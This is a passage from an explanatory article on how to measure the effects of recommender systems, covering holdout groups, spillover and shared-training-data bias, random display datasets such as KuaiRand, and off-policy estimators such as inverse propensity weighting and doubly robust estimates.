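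The two comparisons on X also involve different people. Because the ranked feed was the default, anyone who started on the chronological one had chosen it. These users were slightly older, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits and got similar results. They acknowledge that something unmeasured, such as a desire for control, could both lead people to choose the chronological feed and change how they react to a ranked one. A better test would switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same chronological users.

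A service can avoid earlier exposure to its own recommendations by assigning people to groups when they sign up, as Twitter did with new accounts. Even then, other services have already shaped new subscribers' tastes, and people in a holdout may go elsewhere for recommendations. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that participants moved from Meta's ranked feeds to chronological ones spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. They were therefore more exposed to those two companies' ranking.

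### Shared training data

A catalog that always lists the newest films first isn't affected by other people's data. But many plain catalogs also have a "most watched this week" row, and if 99% of subscribers get recommendations, the recommender largely determines what appears there. Some control groups, like TikTok's, get an older algorithm that may still be retrained on everyone's data.

When two algorithms train on the same pool of data, each one's results depend partly on what the other collected. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

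Suppose the film service tests a new recommender against its old one, with half the subscribers on each. The old one recommends only familiar films. The new one also tries out recent releases, so a model can learn more from its records. Before either recommender has learned from any records, subscribers finish 5 films a month with the old one and 4 with the new one. Training on a full set of the old recommender's records adds 1 film a month to either figure, training on a full set of the new one's adds 3, and training on a mixture adds something in between. The table applies Brennan and colleagues' model to these invented numbers.

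| Design | Films finished, old recommender | Films finished, new recommender | Apparent effect of the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the same recommender (the truth) | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Ordinary experiment with pooled records | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Data-diverted experiment | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Cluster-randomized experiment | 6.25 | 6.75 | +0.5 |

The ordinary experiment picks the wrong winner, because the old recommender gets the benefit of the new one's exploration for free.

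In a *data-diverted* experiment, each recommender trains only on records from its own users. This stops the free riding, but each model has half the data, and the new one loses more because its records were more useful. In a *cluster-randomized* experiment, the service groups subscribers who watch similar things into clusters and gives each cluster one recommender. Most of what a model learns about a person then comes from people with the same recommender. The last row assumes that a quarter of the learning still crosses between clusters.

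Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items, in a setup based on Chaney and colleagues'. In the worst cases, an ordinary experiment overstated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations nearly tenfold. Both remedies reduced the bias, as did a stricter kind of data diversion that also splits the catalog, so each group sees only its own half of the items. In the comparison they highlight, the stricter version worked best and clustering worst, though the ranking changed with how sharply users' tastes fell into groups.

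Clustering doesn't deprive either model of data or items, but it makes the estimates less precise. Brennan and colleagues expect the error to grow by a factor of roughly √(N/C) when N people fall into C clusters. With a million subscribers in 10,000 clusters, the error would be ten times as large. This is probably close to a worst case, since the formula treats everyone in a cluster as a single observation.

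Brennan and colleagues found signs of the same leak in a large commercial recommender. An experiment there boosted recently published content in some countries but not in others. Among the countries without the boost, viewing of recent content rose more in those with viewing habits similar to the boosted countries. We would expect this if the model was learning from the boosted countries' records which new items to recommend elsewhere. They acknowledge that the evidence is a correlation across countries, not a rigorous test.

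*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes keeping all the records but weighting them differently for each model. An extra model uses the features of the user and the item to estimate the chance that each record came from the treatment group. Suppose the groups are equal in size and three-quarters of the records for a certain kind of long video come from the treatment group. Every record for that kind of video then gets a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 when the treatment model retrains, and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 when the control model does. If the estimates are right, each model trains on the mix of records that its own algorithm would have produced.

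Si tested this in a simulation with 1.28 million users, in which two algorithms differed in how much they favored short videos. The table shows the average error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points.

| Training method | Half the users in treatment | One-fifth in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled records | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Separate records (data-diverted) | −0.3 | −1.9 |
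| Weighted records | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the groups were unequal, separating the records worked no better than pooling them. Even when the groups were equal, separating them made results vary about four times as much between runs as weighting did.

Weighting makes false positives much more common. When Si compared two identical algorithms, a standard test with a 5% error rate wrongly reported a difference in the share of short videos in 45% of runs with weighting, 94% with separate records and 4% with pooled records. Weighting and separate records both let the two models diverge by chance, and the standard formula for margins of error doesn't account for this. A company that uses either method needs a new way to calculate those margins and has to train two recommendation models, plus a third model for the weights if it chooses weighting.

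The problem is easier to fix when a holdout's purpose is to supply clean data. The film service can drop the "most watched" row or compute it from the holdout's viewing alone. With 10,000 people in the holdout, the second option would work for popular films but give very noisy counts for the rest.

### Other people and the supply of things to choose from

A recommender can still influence held-out people through the people who use it. If it shows Ben a comedy and he tells a held-out friend about it, the friend's next choice partly reflects the recommender. This happens constantly on a social network, because other users supply the content. Iyer notes that people on the chronological feed in the Meta study often saw posts from friends who were still on ranked feeds. Ranking had influenced what those friends read, which probably affected what they passed on.

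AI influence also reaches held-out users through creators, though more slowly. *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (squidgetx, 2023), written by a former employee of a social media company, criticizes an experiment that turned off ranking for a small share of users for a few weeks. These users spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more posts, which seemed to support ranking. But ranking had influenced what kinds of content people produced for years, so the users without it still saw posts made to suit it.

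Zheng and Zhao (2025), both at the game platform Roblox, describe the same problem in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, from the side of a company that wants to launch a new algorithm. Users, creators and training data have all adapted to the algorithm that most people get, so a new one tested on a few people looks worse than it would after a full launch. Zheng and Zhao define the bias as the effect measured when only some users have the new algorithm, minus the effect if everyone had it.

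Their evidence comes from launches, including that of a new thumbnail format released in two stages. Tests before each stage showed no significant benefit, but the effect after each was positive. They suspect that creators redesigned their thumbnails once the format was widespread, and that the algorithm then promoted whatever did well in it. Changes to the ranking formula also showed small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. Although Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and something else may have changed between the tests and the launches, the pattern is what we would expect if their argument is right.

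People in a holdout see a catalog without recommendations, but the catalog comes from a market that has adapted to them. If a film service has spent five years buying comedies because its recommender could find audiences for them, a newest-first list will be full of comedies, and people in the holdout will watch a lot of them.

Zheng and Zhao suggest raising the new algorithm's share in steps, up to half of all users, and checking whether the measured effect grows. A company could enlarge a holdout in the same way, but by the last step half of its users would have to go without recommendations. Holding out a whole country instead would keep out most of the influence that comes through friends, and also the influence that comes through creators where people mostly watch local material. It would keep out little of the influence that comes through films made for a world market, and the company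 would have only a few countries to compare.

### People who choose a plain feed, and people who leave

European law has created what looks like a much larger source of clean data. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large platforms to offer at least one option for each recommender system that is "not based on profiling", meaning roughly that it doesn't use personal data to predict an individual's interests. Millions of people could be using such feeds, at no cost to any experimenter. (The option need not be chronological. A feed that ranks posts by overall popularity could qualify, and would be full of other people's recommended choices.)

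For a long time, Facebook and Instagram users had trouble keeping the non-profiled feed. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the apps returned to the profiled feed after a user closed them. People who chose the non-profiled feed also lost direct access to features such as direct messages, according to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam gave Meta two weeks to make the apps remember a user's choice of feed (Court of Appeal Amsterdam, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Meta changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026 (DSA Observatory, *Ineffective by design*, 2026).

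Under the old design, anyone who stayed on the non-profiled feed for a month had to choose it repeatedly, which few people care enough to do. A persistent setting should attract a less unusual group, but its members will still have chosen it. If they watch more documentaries than other people, the analyst can't tell whether recommendations discourage watching documentaries or whether documentary lovers dislike recommendations.

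The X experiment shows how unpredictable the error can be. Among people who kept the feed they had started with, 41.0% of those on the ranked feed and 33.4% of those on the chronological one expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment, a gap of 7.6 points. In the randomized comparison, switching the algorithm on added almost the same amount, 7.4 points. For following conservative accounts, the gap between the self-selected groups was 1.8 points, but the randomized effect was 3.7. Without the experiment, nobody could have known that the first gap was close to the randomized effect and the second was only about half of it.

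The legal option may be more valuable as a research tool. Gauthier and colleagues could create a random holdout on X without the company's permission because the chronological setting was available to everyone, and they only had to pay people to use it. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. As in the Twitter study, the researchers compared people by assigned feed, whether or not they had kept to it.

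A random group can become self-selected as people leave. In the X experiment, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds dropped out, against 20.9% of those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues used *Lee bounds* to check whether this affected their results. The method discards people from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have kept the same share. It does this twice, first removing those with the highest scores and then those with the lowest, to get a range for the effect. Here it would discard only about 2% of that group, and the researchers concluded that dropout didn't explain their results.

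Over several years the problem can become much worse. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models a service that people constantly join and leave. Half of the new arrivals get good recommendations (quality 3/4) and half get poor ones (1/4). Within each half, some are patient (3/4) and others impatient (1/4). In each period, a person leaves with probability

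(1 − quality) × (1 − patience)

A patient person with good recommendations has a 1-in-16 chance of leaving, and an impatient one with poor recommendations has a 9-in-16 chance. If the four types arrive in equal numbers, people with good recommendations are half of the arrivals but eventually make up 75% of the users.

We can add a holdout to Ma's model and assume that its plain catalog serves everyone equally badly, with a quality of 1/4. The people whom the recommender would have served well then have no more reason to stay than anyone else, so they remain 50% of the holdout. If those people are the comedy fans, there will be much more comedy viewing outside the holdout than in it, even if the recommender has never changed what anyone watches.

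The film service can reduce this error by recording people's tastes and habits at sign-up and giving more weight to the kinds of people who tend to leave. This corrects only for traits the service has recorded, and it probably hasn't recorded patience.

### What a holdout can still measure

Let Y(r, w) be a person's response, where r is 1 if that person gets recommendations and w is 1 if everyone else does. With random assignment from sign-up, and with dropout under control, a small holdout measures

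Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

This is the effect of giving one person recommendations in a world that already has them. The recommender's total influence is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), which also includes influence that reaches people through friends, shared data and supply.

Suppose comedies make up 60% of viewing among subscribers with recommendations and 50% in the holdout, and would make up 35% if the service had never had a recommender. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 10 percentage points, but the recommender's total effect is 25. Spillover has made the groups more alike, so the difference between them is only a minimum estimate of the total effect, and finding no difference would be weak evidence that the recommender had no influence.

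Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose people watch 10 hours a month with recommendations and 6 in the holdout, where they see a plain list full of films that the service bought for the recommender to match to viewers. If the service had instead bought films for people to find by browsing, the holdout group might watch 8 hours. The recommender would then add only 2 hours of viewing, but the holdout comparison would show 4.

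For many decisions, the smaller question is the right one. If the service is deciding whether to recommend a film to one subscriber tonight, everyone else will have recommendations either way, so it should compare against Y(0, 1). The holdout's choices are also free of personalized ranking and displayed predictions, which makes them a good test of a model that predicts what people would pick from a plain list in today's catalog. To find out what they would pick if the recommender had never existed, the service would need to estimate Y(0, 0), but everyone in a small holdout lives in a world where the recommender exists.

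## Showing items at random

People in a holdout still respond mostly to whatever their plain catalog lists first. If the film service lists the newest films first, it learns a lot about new releases but very little about a documentary from 1994. Random display avoids this. Everyone keeps the recommender, but the service occasionally fills one place on a subscriber's home page with a film chosen at random from the whole catalog.

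To see how this removes selection, suppose the catalog has 1,000 documentaries and Ana would enjoy 300 of them. The recommender classes her as a comedy fan and shows her only the two documentaries it rates most likely to please her. She enjoys both, so its records show a perfect score for documentaries but contain no data on the other 998. If the service instead shows her 20 documentaries chosen at random, she will enjoy about six, or 30%, which is a fair estimate of the share she would enjoy across all 1,000. The margin of error is wide, about plus or minus 20 percentage points, but it shrinks with more random picks. More recommendations from the old system would not have the same effect, because they would still be selected for her predicted enjoyment.

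The *propensity* of an item is the probability that the system shows it to a given person. In a lottery over 10,000 films, every film has a propensity of 1 in 10,000. An ordinary recommender gives most films a propensity at or near zero. If a design makes the propensities known, analysts can reweight the records to correct for unequal chances.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset*, separate biases caused by the system, such as which items it picks and where it puts them, from biases caused by the user, such as going along with public opinion. Choosing items uniformly at random largely removes the system's biases but not the user's. It also doesn't remove anchoring if the service shows a predicted rating beside the randomly chosen film.

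### Random insertion and epsilon-greedy

In *uniform random insertion*, the system adds a random item to an otherwise ordinary feed. The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou does this permanently, according to *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each time the app builds a list of videos, it has a small fixed chance of drawing one video uniformly from the full candidate pool and inserting it at a random position, bypassing all ranking. Kuaishou keeps the responses in a separate stream and trains part of its model on them. The company knows the propensity exactly, because it sets the insertion rate and every video in the pool has the same chance of being drawn.

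Which items are eligible to be shown matters as much as choosing among them at random. The system in *ACT* (2025) picks two random items from those already nominated for a request and shows them in prominent positions. This is a good way to compare rules for ranking the nominated items, but the nomination step still limits what users can see. Ana will see a random documentary only if the system nominates documentaries for her.

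*Epsilon-greedy* exploration shows the top-scoring item most of the time and a random alternative with a small probability ε (epsilon). Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PinDCO*, describe how Pinterest uses it to choose among versions of the same ad. If there are n versions, the top-scoring one has a propensity of 1 − ε and each of the others has ε/(n − 1). With five versions and ε at 4%, the top-scoring version has a 96% chance of being shown and each of the others has a 1% chance. The records are easy to correct because every version has a known propensity above zero, but they provide no information about ads that the system didn't choose in the first place.

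Che (2025) writes in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* that companies typically explore uniformly because it is simple and works with their existing models. Choosing the exploration rate, ε, is harder. Che found that the best schedule depends strongly on how the number of responses between model updates varies over time, so a rate that suits one service may be poor for another.

### Swapping neighbors

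A system can also keep the same items and randomize only their order. Thumbtack, an American marketplace for hiring plumbers, wedding planners and other professionals, did this to find out how much a high position helps. Customers contact the professionals at the top of a list more often, partly because they are better matches and partly because they are at the top. Demsyn-Jones (2022) describes the experiment in *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine*. For half of its traffic, Thumbtack chose one of 11 possible swaps at random and made it if the list was long enough. Ten of the swaps exchanged neighbors, from first and second place down to tenth and eleventh, and the other exchanged eleventh and nineteenth place.

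The table uses invented contact rates to show the calculation.

| | Shown in first place | Shown in second place |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals usually ranked first | 10% | 6% |
| Professionals usually ranked second | 8% | 4.8% |
| Average | 9% | 5.4% |

Without swaps, Thumbtack would see only the 10% and the 4.8%, which suggest that second place is worth 48% as much as first. The averages compare the same professionals in both places and give the right answer, 60%. (This assumes that a position multiplies everyone's chances by the same factor.)

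Each swap has a 4.55% chance of selection, so the propensities are known. The data are mostly about attention, though. Thumbtack can use them to learn how to discount contacts made at the top of a list, but the swaps don't move a professional off the fifth page. The effect of position was much smaller than Thumbtack's earlier, unrandomized estimates, so the company had been giving too much credit for contacts made low on the list.

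Thumbtack rejected shuffling the whole list because customers would have had worse results. Some might also have noticed that the order meant nothing and started reading the list differently. The experiment would then have measured how people treat a shuffled list rather than what Thumbtack wanted to know.

### Exploring where the model is unsure

Most draws in a uniform lottery go to items the person was never going to like. *Thompson sampling* concentrates on items whose predicted scores are uncertain. The system draws a random score for each candidate from its range of plausible scores, then ranks the candidates by the scores drawn. Suppose the film service estimates that Ana has a 60% chance of finishing a certain comedy, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a 50% chance of finishing a documentary, with a standard deviation of 15. The documentary will get the higher score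 about a quarter of the time. If both estimates had a standard deviation of 2 points, that would happen about once in 5,000 draws.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, built a version of this for one of the largest short-video platforms. The variance of a score is

v = σ² · φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

Here φ is a list of 128 numbers that a neural network uses to represent the user and the video together, Σ is the sum of φφᵀ over the training records, and σ² is a constant. The variance is large when the records contain few similar combinations of user and video. In the simplest case, φ is a single number that equals 1 for documentaries and 0 for everything else, so Σ is the number of documentary records, n, and the variance is σ²/n. On the real platform, the model's predictions were less certain for newer and less popular videos, and about equally certain for light and heavy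 users.

This design produces many responses to new and obscure items, but with very unequal propensities. No simple formula gives these propensities when there are hundreds of candidates, but a company that stores the means and variances can estimate them by repeating the draw many times. If the model wrongly predicts with high confidence that Ana dislikes documentaries, Thompson sampling will hardly ever show her one, whereas a uniform lottery would still include them.

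*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google engineers tested on a large short-video service and that narrows exploration further. For each new video, the system estimates the share of viewers who are satisfied, μ, with a standard deviation σ. It doesn't show the video to anyone whose predicted chance of satisfaction is below μ − 2σ. If μ is 40% and σ is 5 points, the cutoff is 30%. This spares people videos they would probably dislike, but the propensity for showing them those videos becomes zero, so the data can't be used to check whether the predictions were wrong.

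### KuaiRand

Most random-display data stay inside companies. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the main public exception for short videos. It contains responses collected on Kuaishou from April 22 to May 8, 2022. The researchers randomly selected more than 200,000 users and put together a pool of 7,583 videos, after removing spam such as advertisements. Each time the app made a list of videos for one of these users, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one video, chosen at random from the list, with one drawn uniformly from the pool. The app recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time. Users didn't know about the experiment.

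Gao and colleagues then dropped users who had seen fewer than ten random videos. This left 27,285 users and 1,186,059 random exposures, or about 43 per user and 156 per video. They kept the intervention probability secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders know that all videos in the pool had equal chances, but not how likely any of them was to appear on a particular list.

The table compares KuaiRand with other public datasets that Gao and colleagues list.

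| Dataset | People | Items | Random exposures | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 290 | 300 | 4,640 | Ratings |
| Yahoo! R3 | 5,400 | 1,000 | 54,000 | Ratings |
| Open Bandit | No user IDs | 80 | 2,691,861 | Clicks |
| Yahoo! R6A | No user IDs | 271 | 45,811,883 | Clicks |
| KuaiRand | 27,285 | 7,583 | 1,186,059 | 12 kinds |

In Coat and Yahoo! R3, the researchers asked people to rate random items, so nobody could skip an item as they might in a feed. The two largest datasets cover few items and don't show which choices came from the same person. KuaiRand has neither problem, but its pool of randomly shown videos is tiny compared with the 32 million videos that the same users saw through ordinary recommendations.

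The ten-exposure filter removed more than 86% of the original users, leaving KuaiRand with a sample of heavy users. Every list had the same chance of an intervention, so people who requested more lists saw more random videos. If that chance were 1%, someone who requested 2,000 lists would almost certainly pass the filter, but only about 1 in 900 people who requested 300 lists would.

Heavy users probably respond differently from light users. *UOEP* (2024) found that KuaiRand users with fewer total clicks also tended to click on a smaller share of what they saw. This is partly because a low click rate itself produces fewer clicks, but if the pattern extends to the people Gao and colleagues dropped, the dataset overstates how often a typical user clicks. The filter distorts comparisons between videos much less, because chance still decided which videos the remaining users saw. Those comparisons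 may be slightly distorted if some people disliked their first few random videos, closed the app and never reached ten.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, compared users' responses to videos shown at random and videos chosen by the recommender. The comparison covered 12,472 users and 5,486 videos that appeared in both sets of records. On average, these users watched 34% of a recommended video and 13% of one shown at random.

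The researchers attribute about 27% of the gap, averaged over 38 content categories, to differences in how often each video appeared in the two sets of records. The other 73% remains when each video is compared with itself across the two sets, and much of it presumably arises because the recommender sends a video to people who will like it. But the 73% is not a measure of how well the recommender matches people with videos, because position, time of day or a user's mood could also contribute, and the dataset doesn't record where on the list a random video appeared or what it replaced.

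Selection affected the level of viewing more than the ranking of the categories. Seven of the ten categories with the highest watch rates were the same in both sets of records, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. For clicks, the correlation was only 0.44. A company that uses click counts from its ordinary records to decide which categories to promote could therefore choose badly.

A little random data can correct a much larger ordinary log. For each category, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the ordinary and random average watch rates from April 22 to 30, then subtracted it from the ordinary average for May 1 to 8. This reduced the average error in a category's watch rate from 18.5 percentage points to 2.5. The result covers one app and one week ahead, and the correction would presumably need regular updates as tastes and videos change.

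### Who pays and who gains

As a rough estimate from the KuaiRand figures, if 1 video in 100 were random, the average share watched would immediately fall from 33.6% to 33.4%, a relative loss of about 0.6%. This estimate doesn't include the effect of people closing the app after seeing a dull video.

In Thumbtack's experiment, swaps lowered the share of visitors who contacted a professional by 0.47% (p = 0.09) and the share who found a match by 0.46% (p = 0.14), though neither loss was statistically significant. The next successful version of its ranking model, which used the new position estimates, raised contacts by 1.6% and matches by 1.7%. A later version that used the estimates more fully added 0.7% and 0.9%. Both versions also included other changes. But even if the position estimates produced only a quarter of the first gain in contacts, Thumbtack would have made up for the lost contacts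 in less time than the experiment took, because all visitors got the better model and only half had been subject to the swaps.

The gain from exploration data can also be very small. At Pinterest, with the same amount of training data, the new model improved a standard measure of prediction accuracy by 0.171% with exploration data and by 0.164% without it. Hao and colleagues report that the whole system raised ad clicks by 3.09%, but they don't isolate how much exploration itself hurt or helped results in live use.

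Careful targeting can reduce the drawbacks of exploration. In the test by Wang, Jiao and colleagues, the filter cut exploratory displays by 20%, while the number of videos the system could recommend grew by 10%. Users were also more satisfied with the exploratory videos they saw.

Ordinary experiments miss much of the benefit of exploration, because the main recommender soon starts showing the good videos it uncovers to the control group too. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users, so that 5% of users saw only one 5% of the catalog and another 5% of users saw only a different 5%. For one group, the system reserved some places for new or little-seen videos. A video left the exploration program once it had enough positive responses, and only responses after that counted toward its success. After three months, the group with exploration had 48% more videos with at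 least 10,000 positive responses and 54% more with at least 10 million.

Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalog from some people for four weeks to find out whether a larger supply of good videos matters to users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss was larger when more videos were hidden and grew over time. They infer that enlarging the supply would raise satisfaction. That is plausible but less certain than the loss they measured, because hiding videos at random removes some that people already love and because, as they acknowledge, the benefit of adding videos may level off.

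Another of their experiments, a data-diverted test, examined whether exploration in some people's feeds benefits others who see no exploratory videos. One group got a feed with Thompson sampling and the other got an ordinary feed. The researchers trained a model on each group's records, then used both models in feeds with no exploration. The model trained on exploratory records led to higher satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing over three months. Kuaishou's live tests of a model trained partly on random insertions also showed gains in long-term engagement and in the diversity of people's interests, though the model's new design may explain some of them.

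Random display shares the burden more fairly than a permanent holdout, because everyone occasionally sees an odd video and everyone can benefit from the data collected. But choosing videos uniformly at random will sometimes show people ones they find upsetting. A company can screen the pool first, as Kuaishou did for spam, but then it learns nothing about the videos it removed.

### What a random sample can miss

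Most people dislike or ignore most of any large catalog, so random items draw few positive responses. If a KuaiRand user liked 2% of random videos, 43 exposures would yield less than one like on average. Such data are good for estimating averages across many people but poor for describing one person's tastes. Even on a large platform, random data can be scarce compared with ordinary logs. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes a test in which a small share of requests had a 50% chance of triggering shopping content. The resulting dataset was orders of magnitude smaller than Pinterest's ordinary logs.

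Testing models on a small random set can also make the wrong one look best. A common measure is *recall at K*, the share of the items a person likes that the model ranks in its top K. Researchers often calculate it on the random items alone, which makes the task far too easy. If a catalog has 3,327 videos and the random set has 80, reaching the top 5 of the 80 is about as hard as reaching the top 208 of the whole catalog, but a person who opens the app sees only the first few.

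Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Debias Can Be Unreliable*, tested this on a dataset in which 1,411 people had responded to almost all of 3,327 videos, so they could calculate true recall. Recall at 5 on a small random set correlated above 0.9 with true recall for lists of more than 100 videos, but below 0.6 for lists shorter than 10. One of the five methods they compared came first on the random set, with 53% of the liked videos in its top five, but last on the full data, with 2.4%.

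Their remedy is to score the entire catalog with the model, find the score of the item just outside the top K, and calculate what share of the liked random items score higher. For the method that had dropped from first to last, the estimate was 2.5%, close to the true value. Each person likes only a few random items, so the estimate is useful only as an average over many people.

People's choices also depend on the other items on the screen. *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study in which people repeatedly chose one educational course from a set of four. Models that ignored the alternatives ranked a course 8 to 10 places higher or lower, out of 50, depending on whether it had appeared beside unpopular or popular rivals. A random video in a Kuaishou feed competes with videos that the recommender picked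 for that user, so people may skip it sooner than they would in a feed of random videos. This is another reason to record everything on the screen.

Random display also can't undo preference shift, so Ana's response to a random documentary still reflects her year of comedies.

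## Estimating from logged data what people would have chosen

Suppose the film service has records of 1,000 visits to its home page. On each visit, it chose at random what to show in one position, with a 90% chance of a comedy and a 10% chance of a documentary. It showed 900 comedies, which got 180 clicks, and 100 documentaries, which got 30. Comedies got six times as many clicks, but they were shown nine times as often. The service wants to know how many clicks it would have got by always showing a comedy, and how many by always showing a documentary.

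*Logged data* are stored records of what the service showed, how likely it was to show it (the *propensity*), and how people responded. *Counterfactual evaluation* uses these records to estimate what would have happened under a different *policy*, or way of choosing what to show. Collecting the records makes the service somewhat worse for users, because some of what they see is chosen at random, but analysts can then test as many policies as they like on the same data.

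### Inverse propensity weighting

The service had a 1-in-10 chance of showing a documentary on each visit, so each documentary click counts as ten. The 30 clicks become 300, or 0.30 per visit. Each comedy click counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the 180 clicks become 200, or 0.20 per visit. By this estimate, always showing documentaries would get 50% more clicks than always showing comedies.

The general formula for the value of a policy π is

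V̂ = (1/n) · Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ

Here n is the number of visits, xᵢ is what the service knew about visit i, aᵢ is the film it showed, and rᵢ is the response (1 for a click, 0 otherwise). p is the propensity, and π is the probability that the new policy would show the same film. For "always show documentaries", π is 1 for documentaries and 0 for comedies, so the comedy records contribute zero to the sum.

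To see why this estimate is unbiased, take a single visit and let r(a) be the response that the person would give to film a. The service shows film a with probability p(a), and the record then contributes π(a)r(a)/p(a). The average over the service's random draws is

Σ p(a) · π(a)r(a)/p(a) = Σ π(a)r(a)

where both sums run over all the films. The propensities cancel, leaving the expected response under the new policy. This requires the service to know the true propensities, and to have given every film that the new policy might show some chance of appearing. It requires no theory about people's tastes.

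In this example, dividing clicks by displays gives the same answers (180/900 and 30/100) because the propensities are the same for everyone. Weighting becomes necessary when the service personalizes. Suppose half of the visits come from comedy fans, who click on 10% of documentaries, and half from documentary fans, who click on 50%. The service shows documentaries mostly to the documentary fans.

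| | Comedy fans | Documentary fans |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 500 | 500 |
| Propensity of a documentary | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Documentaries shown | 10 | 90 |
| Clicks | 1 | 45 |
| Weight of each click | 50 | 5.56 |
| Weighted clicks | 50 | 250 |

The raw click rate of 46% mostly reflects documentary fans. The weighted estimate is 300/1,000, or 30%, which is the correct average for the two groups.

The weights also magnify chance. If a film has click rate v and the same propensity p on every visit, the standard error for "always show this film" is

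√((v/p − v²)/n)

In the original example, this gives about 0.0135 for comedies and 0.054 for documentaries. The estimated advantage of documentaries is 0.10, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.21, so we can't quite conclude from the records that documentaries do better.

If the service had shown documentaries on only 1% of visits, it would have had about ten displays and a standard error of about 0.17. It would have needed roughly 10,000 visits to match the original precision. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) notes that the variance can grow without limit as propensities approach zero.

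### Self-normalized and doubly robust estimates

Suppose the service shows 120 documentaries by chance instead of 100, and people click on 36 of them. Plain weighting gives 0.36, even though the click rate is still 30%. A *self-normalized* estimate divides by the sum of the weights (here 1,200) instead of the number of visits, and gives 0.30.

This removes the error that comes from showing more or fewer documentaries than expected. In the original example, it reduces the documentary's standard error from 0.054 to 0.046, and the 95% interval for the documentary's advantage becomes about 0.01 to 0.19. It also introduces a small bias that shrinks as the number of records grows.

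*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that another correction does at least as well as self-normalizing in large samples. This correction subtracts a fixed baseline from every response before weighting, then adds it back at the end. Self-normalizing is nearly equivalent to using the policy's own value as the baseline, which is often not the best choice.

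In the original example, self-normalizing in effect uses the best baseline, so the two methods tie. With the two groups of fans, it in effect uses 0.30, while the best baseline is about 0.13, close to the comedy fans' click rate of 0.10 because their records have by far the largest weights. The formulas give standard errors of 0.062 for plain weighting, 0.064 for self-normalizing and 0.058 for the best baseline. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalizing a convenient default for very small samples, since analysts have to estimate the best baseline from the data.

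Instead of using weights, an analyst could train a model to predict clicks and average its predictions for the films that the new policy would show. This *direct method* has low variance, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) combines the two approaches in a *doubly robust* estimate, which starts from the model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it.

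Suppose the model predicts that people will click on 25% of documentaries. For the 100 documentaries shown, it predicts 25 clicks, 5 fewer than the actual number. Each of those 5 extra clicks counts as ten, which adds 50 clicks over 1,000 visits, or 0.05 per visit. Adding that to the predicted 0.25 gives an estimate of 0.30.

The table shows what happens when the analyst also gets the propensity wrong. The true click rate is 0.30 and the true propensity is 0.1.

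| Propensity used | Model's prediction | Plain weighting | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The doubly robust estimate is right if either input is right. If both are wrong, its bias is the product of the two errors, here 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. (The 0.5 is one minus the ratio of the true propensity to the one used.)

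It can also be more precise. With the correct propensity and a prediction of 0.25, the standard error is 0.046, about the same as for the self-normalized estimate. Most of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of individual clicks, which even a perfect model of click rates can't remove.

In advertising, people may click on only one display in a thousand. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, found that a click model then hardly reduces the variance of the estimate, because even accurate predictions near 0.001 barely correlate with responses that are all 0 or 1.

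### Films that the service never showed

Suppose a new policy would show comedies on 60% of visits and westerns on 40%, and the service has never shown a western. The comedies contribute 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 clicks per visit. Plain weighting gives 0.12 for the whole policy, as if nobody would click on a western. Self-normalizing gives 0.20, as if people would click on westerns exactly as often as comedies. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.52, and more records without westerns won't narrow that range.

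Self-normalizing can be especially misleading when a computer searches for the best policy. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that a policy can score higher by moving away from the logged data, because that shrinks the sum of the weights in the denominator.

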